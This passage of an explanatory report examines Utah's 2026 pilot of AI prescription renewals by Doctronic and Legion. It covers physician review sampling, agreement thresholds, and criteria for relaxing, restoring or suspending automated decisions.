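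Doctors also objected to how the pilot began. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the head of the state's medical licensing board learned of it from the news, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing it was a doctor. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a fair answer for phase one if the physicians catch the errors, but it won't apply in phase three.

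Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in such plans. Suppose 1 renewal in 500 is dangerous and the service handles 1,000 a month. A 5% sample contains 50 renewals, so each month it has about a 10% chance of including a dangerous one. On average, about 20 dangerous renewals would go out before one appeared in the sample. Pharmacists and patients can also ask for a physician, which may reveal some errors sooner.

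The law professor Michelle Mello objected that Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation of its AI prescription renewal pilot (Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). The state has since begun a review by ten volunteer clinicians and set up a working group with the medical board. In October it announced further health pilots with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

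The case for the pilot is that people who can't easily see a doctor may otherwise run out of medicine, so a fair test would count missed doses as well as wrong renewals. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had no robust evidence of benefits about three months in because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

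### When to relax review and when to restore it

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure during each phase but sets no passing thresholds. Utah did set thresholds for a second company, Legion, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% are both below the first threshold.

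Fixed pass marks make it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results, but these ones leave a lot of uncertainty. Legion could pass the first test with four disagreements, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3.6%. They also still measure agreement. Before an organisation relaxes review, it should know that:

- the upper bound on serious errors, not just the observed rate, is below a limit it set beforehand;
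- this holds for each type of case it plans to release, such as each class of medicine;
- its reviewers caught enough planted errors for their agreement to mean something;
- the software did not change during the test.

The last condition matters in Utah because Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may be sensible, given the overly cautious referrals, but results from the old settings wouldn't show that the newly approved renewals were safe, so the company should test those separately.

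An organisation can reduce review in steps, starting with the lowest-risk cases, for example by checking half of them instead of all, then a fifth. It also has to keep enough reviewers to restore full review. If 1,000 renewals a day each need a six-minute check, full review takes 100 hours of physicians' time a day. A company without enough physicians to do this would have to accept fewer requests.

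The organisation should decide in advance which results would trigger a return to full review. Suppose it tolerates serious errors in 0.5% of decisions and audits 300 decisions a month. At that error rate, it should expect to find one or two serious errors a month and would find five or more in only about 2% of months, so five is a reasonable trigger. If the true rate rose to 2%, a month's audit would find five or more about 72% of the time. A new software version, a new group of patients or a sharp fall in the hit rate should also restore full review for the affected cases, without waiting for the monthly count.

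Restoring review should take less evidence than relaxing it, because an unnecessary week of checks usually costs less than a week of undetected errors.

### When to suspend the system

More review is useful only if the reviewers can contain the problem. An organisation should stop the automated decisions, at least for the affected cases, if any of these happens:

- A decision causes or nearly causes severe harm, and nobody can explain why or identify the other cases at risk.
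- Overrides fail to take effect, or the stop control doesn't work.
- Reviewers miss most planted errors of a dangerous kind, and the software is not safe enough to run without them.
- The queue grows so long that harm occurs before anyone opens the case.
- Serious errors keep appearing among decisions that the software had classed as safe.
- The logs are incomplete, or the supplier withholds the data needed to investigate.

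The person on duty should be able to suspend the system without waiting for a committee, and someone who doesn't depend on its savings or revenue should decide when it restarts. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason. But patients who rely on a renewal service still need their medicine on the day it stops, so a suspension plan has to name the clinicians who will take over their requests.
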